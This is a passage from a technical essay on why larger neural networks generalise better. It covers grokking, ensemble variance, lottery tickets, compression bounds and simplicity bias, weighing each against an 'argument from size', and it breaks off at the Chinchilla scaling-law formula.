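Gradient descent also learns some patterns before others. In linear regression, the remaining error along a direction with strength λ is multiplied by 1 − tλ at every step, where t is the step size. If t is 0.5, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error in a direction with λ = 1 but only about 5% where λ = 0.01. Simon and colleagues explain that the effect is more pronounced in networks of several layers without non-linear units, which tend to learn patterns one at a time, strongest first. Smaller starting weights, more depth, noisier batches and weight decay all strengthen this tendency.

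Ordinary networks often behave similarly. Mingard and colleagues cite several studies, with different measures of complexity, in which SGD learned simpler aspects of the data before more complicated ones. This helps explain why early stopping works, since it keeps the strong patterns and leaves out much of the noise. The learning order explains less about exact fits. In linear regression, for example, training until the error is zero learns every pattern needed for the fit, so the order no longer affects the result.

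"Strong" also differs from "short to describe". A rule with a short description can still be slow to learn, such as the parity of an unknown subset of bits. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and learns the short rule much later.

### Grokking

Power and others reported grokking in 2022 in Transformers trained on small arithmetic tasks. One task was division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that, when multiplied by b, leaves a remainder of a after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training problems while their test accuracy was near chance. After much more training, test accuracy rose to 100%.

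One account attributes the delay to weight decay. A network can memorise answers quickly, but storing each one separately requires large weights. The general rule takes longer to learn but can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once the network fits its training data, the two solutions have almost the same loss, and weight decay slowly shifts the network to the one with smaller weights. Theory gives some support to this later shift. Simon and colleagues note that with very weak weight decay and unlimited time, training first minimises the loss and then minimises the norm of the weights without increasing the loss.

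On this account, more data should favour the rule. If memorising takes one unit of norm per example and the rule takes 500 in total, the rule needs less norm only when there are more than 500 examples. However, the preference is for small weights, and it favours the short rule only because the rule happens to need less norm in these tasks.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that grokking and double descent have a common cause. They describe training as a race between three kinds of pattern: heuristics that are fast to learn and generalise well, patterns that fit the training data fairly quickly but generalise badly, and patterns that are slow to learn but generalise well. The probability that a pattern gets a training example right at time t is

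p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

where γ is now its highest success rate, α its speed of learning, and b the time at which it reaches half that rate. Changing only the success rates of the first and third kinds turns a double descent curve into a grokking curve. In division modulo 97, the fast heuristic is that zero divided by anything is zero. Networks learned it early, which briefly lifted test accuracy above chance before memorisation began.

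Davies and colleagues also cite experiments that support the idea for double descent during training. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the second descent by adjusting the learning rates of different layers so that the layers learned at the same speed. But the three-pattern model assumes that training eventually prefers the slow pattern, so it cannot explain where that preference comes from. Weight decay is a further difficulty because it speeds up grokking, but in work on double descent it can prevent a network from learning slow patterns. Davies and colleagues suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by hindering memorisation, but they did not test this.

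Davies and colleagues tested whether model size plays the same role as training time. If it does, grokking should also appear when networks grow and the number of training steps stays fixed. They trained Transformers on the division task with different embedding dimensions (the length of the vector that represents each number), some for 400,000 steps. As the dimension increased, test loss first fell, then rose sharply around the size at which networks began to fit the training set, and finally fell again. Accuracy on new problems improved only at sizes well beyond those needed to memorise the training problems.

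This is the closest match so far to the argument from size, because the larger networks moved from memorising to a rule that works on new problems. It does not show that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to represent the rule. Grokking also depends on training time, so a smaller network might have found the same rule after more steps.

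## Explanations that need no preference for simplicity

A small network that misses a rule may need only more training time or luckier starting weights. In that case, a larger network could do better without finding a simpler solution. One explanation of this kind relies on the fact that networks with the same architecture and training data make different predictions on new inputs when their random starting weights differ. These differences are smaller between wider networks.

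### Averaging out the random start

Suppose we train a very large number of networks of one width on the same data, each from a different start. Their predictions for an input x have an average f̄(x), and each network deviates from it by some amount. With squared error, the typical error of one network is

noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that no predictor can avoid, bias² is the squared error of f̄, and variance is the average squared deviation from f̄. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of m networks, has the same noise and bias² as a single network, but its variance is 1/m as large because the networks' independent deviations partly cancel.

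For example, suppose noise and bias² add up to 0.10 and the variance is 0.08. The error of an ensemble of m networks is then 0.10 + 0.08/m, which is 0.18 for one network, 0.14 for two, 0.12 for four and 0.104 for 20. Adding more networks cannot bring the error below 0.10.

Suppose that doubling the width also halves the variance and leaves f̄ unchanged. Doubling the width then helps exactly as much as averaging two networks, so an ensemble of small networks should match one wide network. This explanation doesn't require the wide network to have a short description. But it assumes that f̄ is already a good predictor, so it doesn't explain why networks of any width generalise.

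In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues tested a 1992 claim that bias falls and variance rises as a network gets more hidden units. For each width, they trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, using ten samples of the training data and ten random starts for each. This let them separate the variance due to the start from that due to the sample. Past the interpolation threshold, the variance due to the start fell steadily with width, while that due to the sample levelled off. The total variance still fell with width when they trained on only 100 MNIST digits, and when they replaced SGD with methods that use all the data at each step.

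Linear regression shows why the starting coefficients affect predictions less in a larger model. Training doesn't change the part of the starting coefficients that is at right angles to the training inputs. If each of N coefficients starts with a variance of 1/N, this part adds ‖x⊥‖²/N to the variance of the prediction for x, where x⊥ is the part of x at right angles to the training inputs. This contribution shrinks as N grows, provided the norm of the inputs doesn't grow. But Neal and colleagues also found that bias fell with width, meaning that the average prediction improved, so lower variance cannot account for all of the benefit in their networks.

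Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, tested the prediction about ensembles more directly. They trained five-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones. The test error of single networks peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly, but that of an ensemble that averaged 20 networks was nearly flat past the threshold. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where single networks just past the threshold were 67% to 72% accurate and ensembles of 20 reached about 80.7%. The widest single networks reached just under 77.5%, even though each had far more parameters than the 20 small networks together.

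Their theory predicts that the deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√width. A small shift in the boundary between two classes adds little error if the average boundary is close to the best one, so the extra error is roughly proportional to the square of the deviation, and therefore to 1/width. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* found that the test error of the ensemble average hardly depended on width, whether or not the networks learned their own features.

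### An exact case with random features

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that an infinite ensemble of random-feature models makes exactly the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features. The result holds under mild conditions for minimum-norm solutions with more features than training examples. The average prediction therefore does not depend on the number of features once they outnumber the training examples, so any benefit from adding more must come from lower variance.

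If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance for p features and n examples is

C / (p − n − 1)

where C depends on the data and the new input but not on p. This formula gives both the peak near p = n and the fall beyond it. It also lets us compare an ensemble with a single model that has the same total number of features. With 1,000 examples:

| Features in each small model | Variance of one small model | Average of four small models | One model with four times the features |
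|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 | C/1,000 | C/4,000 | C/7,003 |
| 11,001 | C/10,000 | C/40,000 | C/43,003 |
| 101,001 | C/100,000 | C/400,000 | C/403,003 |

The single large model is always slightly better, but far past the threshold the difference almost vanishes. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, reached a similar conclusion for models with a penalty on large coefficients. They showed that with the best choice of penalty, dividing a fixed number of features among several models always raises the expected error. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images, the increase was small until the number of features per model fell to about the number of training examples.

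Averaging therefore explains the second descent in random-feature models, the case that the argument from computation explained least well. The minimum-norm rule is still needed to select a good fit in each model, but its preference for small norms doesn't have to become stronger as the model grows.

### Ensembles against single wide networks

Trained networks only sometimes match this theory. Dern and colleagues found that ensembles and single larger networks with the same total number of parameters predicted Californian house prices about equally well. They also cite Abe and others (2022), who compared ensembles with single larger networks, such as four ResNet18s with one ResNet18 four times as wide. The predictions of the two were strongly correlated across inputs, including on data unlike the training data.

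*On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2021) reports that the average accuracy of ensembles on small image datasets was about 1% to 5% higher than that of wider single networks. Geiger and colleagues also found that ensembles of networks just past the threshold did slightly better than ensembles of much larger networks. If the larger networks had found simpler and better rules, their ensembles should have kept that advantage.

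A single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones on harder tasks with more data. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* compared their training losses on ImageNet and on text. Averaging narrow networks helped, but the remaining gap between the ensemble and one wide network was much larger than the part that averaging removed. The paper calls this remaining gap the "bias of narrower width". These networks saw each example only once or a few times, so the result bears more on the joint-scaling claim than on the comparison of exact fits. When networks were trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, both the bias and the variance in test performance were close to zero at large widths. With half of the labels wrong, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

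The amount of data also affects how much averaging can help. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit polynomials and found that the number of examples at which the random start caused half of the test error grew with the square root of the width. The error of an infinitely wide network on this task falls as 1/P² for P examples, while the variance due to the start is about 1/width, so the two are equal when P is about √width. A network 100 times as wide can therefore use about ten times as much data before its random start becomes the main source of error. Learning features, or averaging 20 networks, delayed this point.

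A task with a known rule can distinguish the averaging explanation from the four-premise argument. Suppose that several small networks have memorised the answers to a set of sums, and each gives arbitrary answers to new ones. Averaging their answers will not produce the rule for addition unless their errors share a weak signal. If a larger network answers the new sums correctly, it must have learned something that the average of the small ones lacks. The division experiment by Davies and colleagues seems to fit this pattern, since only the larger Transformers did well on new problems, but nobody averaged the smaller ones to check.

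Averaging also weakens the evidence from smoothness. Random deviations make a network's output more sensitive to its input, so sensitivity should fall with width even if the average function stays the same. Geiger and colleagues fitted the typical slope of the output in their digit experiment with 2.1 + 51/N^(1/4), where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, the slope falls from 7.2 at 10,000 parameters to 3.7 at a million. Nearly all of the 51/N^(1/4) term comes from the random initialisation.

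*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* goes further. It describes modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones and treats this as a reason to doubt that they learn long chains of reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that larger networks generalise better because they can compute for longer. The experiments with looped Transformers count against a strong version of this doubt, since running the same layer repeatedly made them much better at addition.

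### More attempts in parallel

A large network may also do better because more of its parts start out close to something useful. Frankle and Carbin's work on "lottery tickets" in 2018 made this idea popular. Their procedure is:

1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune it by removing a share of the weights closest to zero.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their starting values.
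5. Retrain what is left, and repeat the cycle to make the network smaller still.

On small image tasks, Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks with less than a fifth of the full network's weights that, when trained from their original starting weights, learned as quickly as the full network and reached similar accuracy. When they gave the same subnetworks new random weights, these learned more slowly and were less accurate. They called a subnetwork whose starting weights let it train well a winning ticket, and conjectured that large networks train well because they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets.

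The number of candidate sets of units grows quickly with the width of a layer. A layer of 20 units contains 4,845 different sets of four, and a layer of 40 contains 91,390. If one set in 10,000 has usable initial weights, the smaller layer contains about 0.5 such sets on average and the larger layer about nine.

"Search" means something different here than in Hubinger's argument, where the larger network gains new algorithms. With lottery tickets, the small network may be able to carry out the right algorithm, but it has fewer chances of starting near it. Having more chances also need not favour simple solutions. Going from 20 units to 40 multiplies the number of pairs by about four but the number of sets of four by about 19, so structures that need more units gain the most chances.

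The evidence for lottery tickets is mixed. In larger networks, researchers usually had to rewind the weights to their values early in training instead of their starting values. Liu and others reported in 2018 that, with a well-chosen learning rate, the original starting weights gave no advantage over new random ones. The procedure also finds a ticket only after training the full network, so it does not show that ordinary training works by finding one. Pruning shows that far fewer weights are enough for the solution, but a narrow network might still be unable to run it, because the surviving weights may be spread over most of the original units.

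Moving a solution from a large network to a small one would be a better test. If the small network can run the solution and keeps it during further training, the large network's advantage was that it could find the solution. If the solution needs more computation than the small network can perform, no number of attempts would help. Peleg and Hein's narrow network is evidence for the first possibility, since it could represent a good solution that SGD did not find when data were scarce.

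### The XOR problem

Brutzkus and Globerson (2019) analysed a task in which we can see what the extra attempts achieve. Each input is a list of pairs of numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is positive if at least one pair contains two equal numbers, and negative otherwise. This extends the classic XOR problem of deciding whether two values differ. The network scans the pairs with a set of detectors, some counting towards a positive answer and others towards a negative one.

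Four detectors, one for each possible pair, are enough for the rule. But a small network can fit its training data without learning the whole rule. Suppose that every positive training example contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A network that detects only (1, 1) will classify all of these correctly, but fail on a new example that contains (−1, −1) but not (1, 1).

A larger network is less likely to miss a pattern. Suppose, for simplicity, that each positive detector learns whichever of the two patterns it starts closer to, and that either is equally likely. Two detectors then cover both patterns half of the time, while ten cover both in 511 cases out of 512. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that the larger network in their setting generalises better for this kind of reason. Its extra detectors do little harm because training makes them cluster around the few directions that matter. Brutzkus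 and Globerson also observed similar behaviour in a small convolutional network on MNIST.

Both networks can express the correct rule, so the larger one's advantage does not come from having more algorithms available. It is also unclear whether its solution is simpler. "Two equal numbers" is a short description, but the network needs two different detectors to implement it, while the small network that misses a pattern uses only one. Here, greater width helps the network learn more of the relevant patterns.

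*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) offers some support from image networks. The hidden layers of wide networks contained information about the input that seemed to be missing from narrow networks with the same test accuracy. When the researchers trained a linear classifier for a new task on each network's hidden features, the wide networks' features worked substantially better. Networks with the same test accuracy on the original task can therefore differ in how much they have learned.

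Ensembles may also work partly by combining features that different networks have learned. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which found a lower limiting loss for ensembles of language models than for one ever-larger model, cites an explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li. If any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. A likely reason is that the units of one network share the same error signal, so once one feature fits the training data, little error remains from which to learn the other features. This would explain why an ensemble can beat a wide network even though both make many attempts in parallel.

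### Whether wide networks are easier to train

The third explanation is that wide networks are easier to train by gradient descent. A narrow network may be able to represent a good solution but learn it very slowly, or get stuck before reaching it. Neal and colleagues cite several theoretical results in which greater width helps gradient descent reach the lowest possible training loss.

This could explain much of the joint-scaling claim, including why narrow networks fall behind wide ones as training goes on. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* suggests a cause, based on a simplified model and trained image networks. Each network learns some directions quickly and others slowly. The range of speeds was similar at all widths, but more of the task lay in the slow directions in narrow networks.

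Ease of training explains the fixed-data claim less convincingly, because all the networks past the threshold fit their training data. Geiger and colleagues used a loss that reaches exactly zero once every example is correct by a set margin, and stopped training there. The larger networks still did better on new digits. Neal and colleagues kept training long after their networks had fitted every example, and the further training did not change the overall trend.

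Ease of training could still affect which exact fit a network reaches. When Neal and colleagues used only 100 digits, they had to choose a suitable step size for each width, because with a single step size the bias no longer fell steadily as width increased. Some of what looks like an effect of width can come from a training recipe that suits some widths better than others.

To test this explanation against the four-premise argument, one could train the small network for more steps, with settings tuned for it. If it then learns the same rule and matches the larger network, it was only slower. If it fits the training data but never improves on new examples, it may be unable to run the rule, or training may have failed to find it. Starting the network from a hand-built version of the rule would distinguish these two cases.

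### Different algorithms for the same sum

The most direct test would be to identify the algorithms that networks of different sizes learn. Researchers have done this for small arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo a prime number. In 2023 Nanda and others reverse-engineered a small Transformer that had learned this task. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and used trigonometric identities to add the angles.

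Zhong and others then found, also in 2023, that similar networks can solve the task in a different way. They called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. The Clock multiplies coordinates to add the angles α and β. The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum of the angles, which determines the answer. The first factor shrinks to zero when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so the midpoint then gives no information about the sum. Using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each, reduces this problem. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions. Small changes in these settings could abruptly change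 which method the network learned.

These results show that architecture can change how a network computes the same answers, but not that wider networks learn shorter algorithms. Both methods can solve the whole task, so Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish them. McCracken and others argued in 2025 that the two are versions of one more general algorithm, in which case the switch is less fundamental than it first seemed.

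A study of this kind would support the four-premise argument only if it found that the wide network had learned a rule that is shorter than the narrow network's method but needs more computation than the narrow network can perform. If the narrow network could run the same rule, the wide network's advantage would have to come from better search or easier training.

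## Whether simpler fits predict better

Even if a study found that a wide network had learned a shorter rule than a narrow one, the argument from size would still need its fourth premise, that simpler fits predict new data better. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, argue that the statistical theorems that appear to prove this premise concern a different kind of simplicity.

### Simple classes and simple functions

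The classical theorems guarantee that empirical error stays close to true risk when a model class has low capacity. Structural risk minimisation extends this guarantee to rich classes by dividing them into subclasses of rising capacity. The learner picks the function that minimises empirical error plus a penalty for the capacity of its subclass, so it may choose a function that fits the data less well but belongs to a simpler subclass.

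Both versions are forms of Occam's razor, and neither assumes that the world is simple. If the class is too simple for the task, the statistician will see a high training error.

A class can have low capacity even if its members are very complicated. Take a class of two functions, each of which gives an arbitrary label to every possible image. Describing either one would take an enormous number of bits. But with 500 examples, both empirical errors will be within seven percentage points of the true risks with 95% probability, because only two functions have a chance to fit by luck. Simple functions do tend to form small classes, since there are few short descriptions, so it is easy to confuse low capacity with simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to such results.

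The newer explanations of why networks generalise concern single functions. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these explanations usually identify a bias that decides which exact fit the learner returns, such as a preference for small norms, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that this preference is good for prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the last step in the way the classical theorems support low capacity, and they say that the word "simplicity" is now used in place of such a theorem.

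Every learner needs a bias that suits its task, so the newer explanations are not alone in relying on one. The classical theory also needs a suitable class to reach a low true risk, but its guarantee that the training error is close to the true risk holds for any class of low capacity. A learner that always fits its training data exactly has no such safeguard. Its training error is zero whatever its bias, so a bad bias shows up only on new data.

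### A guarantee for short descriptions

Researchers who favour the explanation by simplicity reply that a suitable theorem has existed for decades. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, both rely on it. Before seeing any data, give every function h on a countable list a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

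R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where R(h) is the true risk, R̂(h) the empirical error and n the number of training examples. The proof is short:

1. For one function fixed in advance, the probability that its true risk exceeds its empirical error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Allow each function a failure probability of δ × P(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.
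3. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for all the functions at once, including the one that training picks.

A simplicity prior sets P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, so ln(1/P(h)) = K(h) ln 2. If h compresses to a file of C bits, this term is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. A guarantee for a trained network therefore requires only its training error and the size of its compressed file.

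For example, suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 4,000 bits. With δ = 5%, its true risk is at most 16.7%. The table of random labels for the same images takes about 166,000 bits, so its bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Unlike classical measures of capacity, the bound can therefore distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Wilson reports a published bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters.

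Goldblum and colleagues also argue that real data suit learners that prefer short descriptions. Under David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples, 50% for two classes, when every possible labelling is equally likely. But almost all of those labellings have no pattern. Fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real labels do have patterns, and Goldblum and colleagues used classifiers to compress the labels of several real datasets. A classifier that gave every correct CIFAR-10 label a probability of 0.9 would reduce the storage needed for the training labels from 166,000 bits to about 7,600, plus the description of the classifier.

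In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, so a design suited to photographs should not have helped. The networks still predicted well, and the compression bound came close to their test error. The researchers conclude that a preference for simplicity explains nearly all of the networks' success on these tables.

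### What the guarantee assumes

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. That depends on the data, so the link between simplicity and prediction still rests on an assumption about the learning problem.

The proof supports them because it works for any weights. Goldblum and colleagues themselves use equal weights to show that one can safely choose among 100 million models by their accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99% probability, the formula puts the chosen model's true risk at most 2.4 percentage points above its error on those examples (they state a looser 3.4), however complicated the models are. A prior that favoured a particular set of very complicated functions would give those functions the tight guarantees. Wilson agrees about the mathematics, writing that any prior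 is allowed and that a mismatched one makes the bound loose.

The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. Sterkenburg points out that a sequence's complexity can differ by any amount between two languages if the languages are chosen after seeing the sequence. Someone could even design a language in which a particular trained network can be written in one bit. The theorem rules this out by requiring the weights to be chosen before seeing the data, but whoever fixes the language in advance is still guessing which functions will be useful.

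The bound is still useful because, for a network with low training error and a short file, its guarantee assumes only that the data are drawn independently from one distribution.

 

Premise 4 is a claim about how networks rank, however, and the bound does not rank them. For two networks that fit 50,000 examples exactly, with descriptions of 2,000 and 4,000 bits, the bounds on true risk are about 11.9% and 16.7%. The true risks could still be 9% and 5%, in which case the network with the shorter description would have the better guarantee but the higher error.

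Wilson adds that recent bounds become tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks compress better. He calls why they compress better an open question, but suggests that simple, flat solutions (those where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss) fill a growing share of the parameter space. Peleg and Hein's random fits give little support to that suggestion, since they were no better in wider networks. Goldblum and colleagues also found that larger versions of GPT-3, a family of language models, gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i. Both findings concern whether larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity. A small example can isolate the separate question of whether that bias helps.

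### Two worlds with the same training data

The linear model from earlier is trained on one example, whose d features and label all equal 1. Its minimum-norm solution gives every feature a weight of 1/d, so the norm is 1/√d, which falls as features are added. The model's prediction for a new example is the average of that example's features.

Two worlds could have produced this example. In the single-signal world, one feature always equals the target, which is 1 or −1, and the others are independent random signs. The model gives the useful feature a weight of only 1/d, so the missing signal contributes a squared error of (1 − 1/d)². The other features add (d − 1)/d² of noise, for a total expected squared error of 1 − 1/d. In the shared-signal world, every feature is the target plus its own independent noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging the features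 keeps the target and cancels most of the noise, so the expected squared error is 1/d.

| Features | Norm of the weights | Error, single-signal world | Error, shared-signal world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two worlds have the same learned weights, and therefore the same norm, compressed size and smoothness. No measurement of the trained model or its training data could show whether adding features had helped. If "simple" means "small norm", premises 2 and 3 hold exactly in both worlds, but premise 4 holds in only one.

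A training example with every feature equal to 1 is unlikely in either world, but the contrast also holds for other examples. In the single-signal world, the error is 1 − 1/d for any training example. In the shared-signal world, a typical example gives an error that approaches 1/4 instead of 0 as features are added, so adding features still helps. Wilson demonstrates double descent with a linear model that has shared-signal features.

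The result reverses if "simple" means using few features rather than having a small norm. Suppose the single-signal world has 1,000 features and the learner sees 20 examples. A learner that looks for one feature matching all the labels will almost always find the right one, because a wrong feature matches all 20 by chance about once in a million times. The minimum-norm solution still has an error of about 0.98. In the shared-signal world, a rule that uses a single feature has an error of at least 0.5, however many features there are. Both meanings of "simple" are reasonable, and which one predicts better depends on the world.

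For polynomials too, whether a larger class helps depends on how the prior ranks its members. In a standard textbook, a Bayesian comparison favours a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that favours smaller values for the higher-order coefficients, the comparison can favour an arbitrarily high order. In his experiments on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial whose higher-order coefficients were penalised more did at least as well at every sample size as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one.

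### Inferring simplicity from success

Hubinger's shortcut is to argue in the other direction, that since larger networks predict better, they must be closer to a simplicity prior. This assumes both premise 4 and its converse, that only simplicity makes a learner predict better.

A fit that predicts better is not always simpler, because averaging many networks can lower the test error without making the result any simpler to describe. The shortcut assumes premise 4, so its conclusion cannot count as evidence for that premise.

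Better prediction does not always mean that a model is closer to a simplicity prior. Going from 1 feature to 100 lowers the error from 1 to 0.01 in the shared-signal world and raises it from 0 to 0.99 in the single-signal world. If lower error meant being closer to the prior, the larger model would be closer than the smaller one in the first world and further away in the second. But the larger model learns the same weights in both worlds, so its distance from any fixed prior is the same. One could avoid the contradiction by defining "simple" as whatever predicts well in a given world, but premise 4 would then be true by definition and explain nothing.

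Independent support for the claim that simpler fits predict better would have to come from facts about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible sources. The boldest is a general principle that the world is simple. They object that the success of machine learning may be evidence for this principle, but it is also what the principle was supposed to explain. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. This seems plausible for curated photographs, but less so for text gathered from the internet.

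The third is to justify a particular bias only for a particular kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that networks succeed on photographs because real images have specific statistical regularities that the networks are well suited to exploit. It is unclear whether a preference for those regularities counts as a preference for simplicity. This approach fits the experimental evidence best, since the same preference helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

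### Shortcuts and the amount of data

Shortcut learning is a common way for a simpler fit to predict worse. If most photographs of water birds show water in the background, a classifier can do well by recognising water, which is easier than recognising birds. It then fails on a water bird standing on land.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will use such a shortcut. They treat learning as a choice of the model with the lowest total cost in bits:

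total cost = L(p) + N × (average bits per label)

Here L(p) is the description length of the model p, and N is the number of training examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a proper rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The shortcut gives the shorter total description until N reaches 5,000, after which the rule does.

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour, which was an easy but unreliable clue, and a small watermark, which was highly predictive but could only be used by memorising many patterns. They estimated L(p) from the extra loss a network had on new examples before it learned to use a given feature. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which trained networks changed the feature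 they relied on most.

More data had opposite effects in the two parts of the experiment. When the networks could rely on either colour or the digit's shape, more data moved them from colour, the shortcut, to shape. When they could rely on either shape or watermarks, more data moved them from shape to watermarks, which would fail on images from a new source. A preference for simplicity therefore did harm in the first part and, up to a certain amount of data, gave some protection in the second.

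The high correlation is weaker evidence about simplicity in general than it looks. The study calls a feature "simple" if the same kind of network learns it from few examples, so the measure already contains information about the behaviour it predicts. Marty and colleagues also assumed that a model uses only one kind of feature at a time, but their networks shifted gradually from one kind to another. The results are more relevant to the transfer claim than to the fixed-data claim, because the harm appears only when the new data come from a different source.

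A stronger preference for simplicity can help even with transfer. Chang and colleagues adjusted this preference in CLIP image encoders by smoothing their units or rescaling their internal signals. Models with a stronger preference for simplicity were more accurate on images unlike the training data. However, the more complicated models did better against direct adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake.

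### Tasks that suit more complicated functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the usual preference for simplicity is too strong. Earlier work had traced much of this preference to ReLU units, so the team let the data determine the shape of the units' response. They represented it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed response, and an outer loop changed the response to lower the error on held-out examples. Each round started from new random weights, so the response had to work for more than one network. The team measured complexity by how much a network's output rose and fell along straight paths between training examples.

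On ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions brought almost no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant that practitioners already use. The standard preference for simplicity therefore seems close to ideal for these images, perhaps because researchers developed network designs on such tasks.

Other tasks gave different results:

- When networks had to output the class of an image as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the learned responses improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complicated functions.
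- On 16 datasets in table form, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned responses closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets.
- On images that combined a digit with a photograph, both of which indicated the label, ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. A different response shifted them towards the photograph, though with enough training they returned mainly to the digit.
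- On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, one response learned for all of them together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. On modular addition, learned responses also removed most of the delay seen in grokking.

The results on tabular data do not contradict those of Goldblum and colleagues. A preference for simplicity can be good enough for a network to predict well even when another bias would work better on the same data. Teney and colleagues accept that the preference is very effective on average.

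The experiments measured complexity by smoothness, which limits what they show about short programs. Modular addition has a very short description, but its output jumps whenever the sum passes a multiple of the modulus. The activation function learned for this task resembled a sine wave, which suits a repeating pattern, so a network that uses it may compute a less smooth function with a shorter description. The arithmetic results therefore count against a preference for smooth functions but are compatible with a preference for short programs, which is the preference the argument from size relies on. The outer loop also used held-out data to fit the activation function to each task, an advantage the ReLU networks did not have.

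Teney and colleagues reused some of the learned responses in networks of other widths, and accuracy changed with width in much the same way as for ReLU networks. They cite their earlier finding that width affects what a network can represent but not its inductive bias. If that is right, widening a network can't correct a bias that doesn't suit the task or strengthen one that does.

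## Whether the explanations carry over to large language models

Most of the experiments so far used small networks that fit their training data exactly. A large language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and it is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Its loss on a token is −ln p nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so a model could only reach zero loss by memorising how each training text continues.

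Large language models usually don't have enough capacity to fit their training data exactly. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model described in *EfficientLLM* (2025), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If its loss is about 2 nats per token, it would have to store about 4 trillion more bits to fit those tokens exactly. By one estimate, discussed below, a Transformer can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. For Chinchilla, that is about 250 billion bits, or 6% of what an exact fit needs.

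An account of how training chooses among exact fits therefore doesn't apply directly. The second premise of the argument from size needs a weaker form, in which training trades accuracy against simplicity, as in the total number of bits that Marty and colleagues used. In that case, a larger model may do better because it has room for more accurate rules, whether or not they are simpler. The relevant claim is then the joint-scaling claim, which is supported mainly by the scaling laws.

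### What the scaling laws measure

Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling law for language models in 2020. The simpler formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 became the standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

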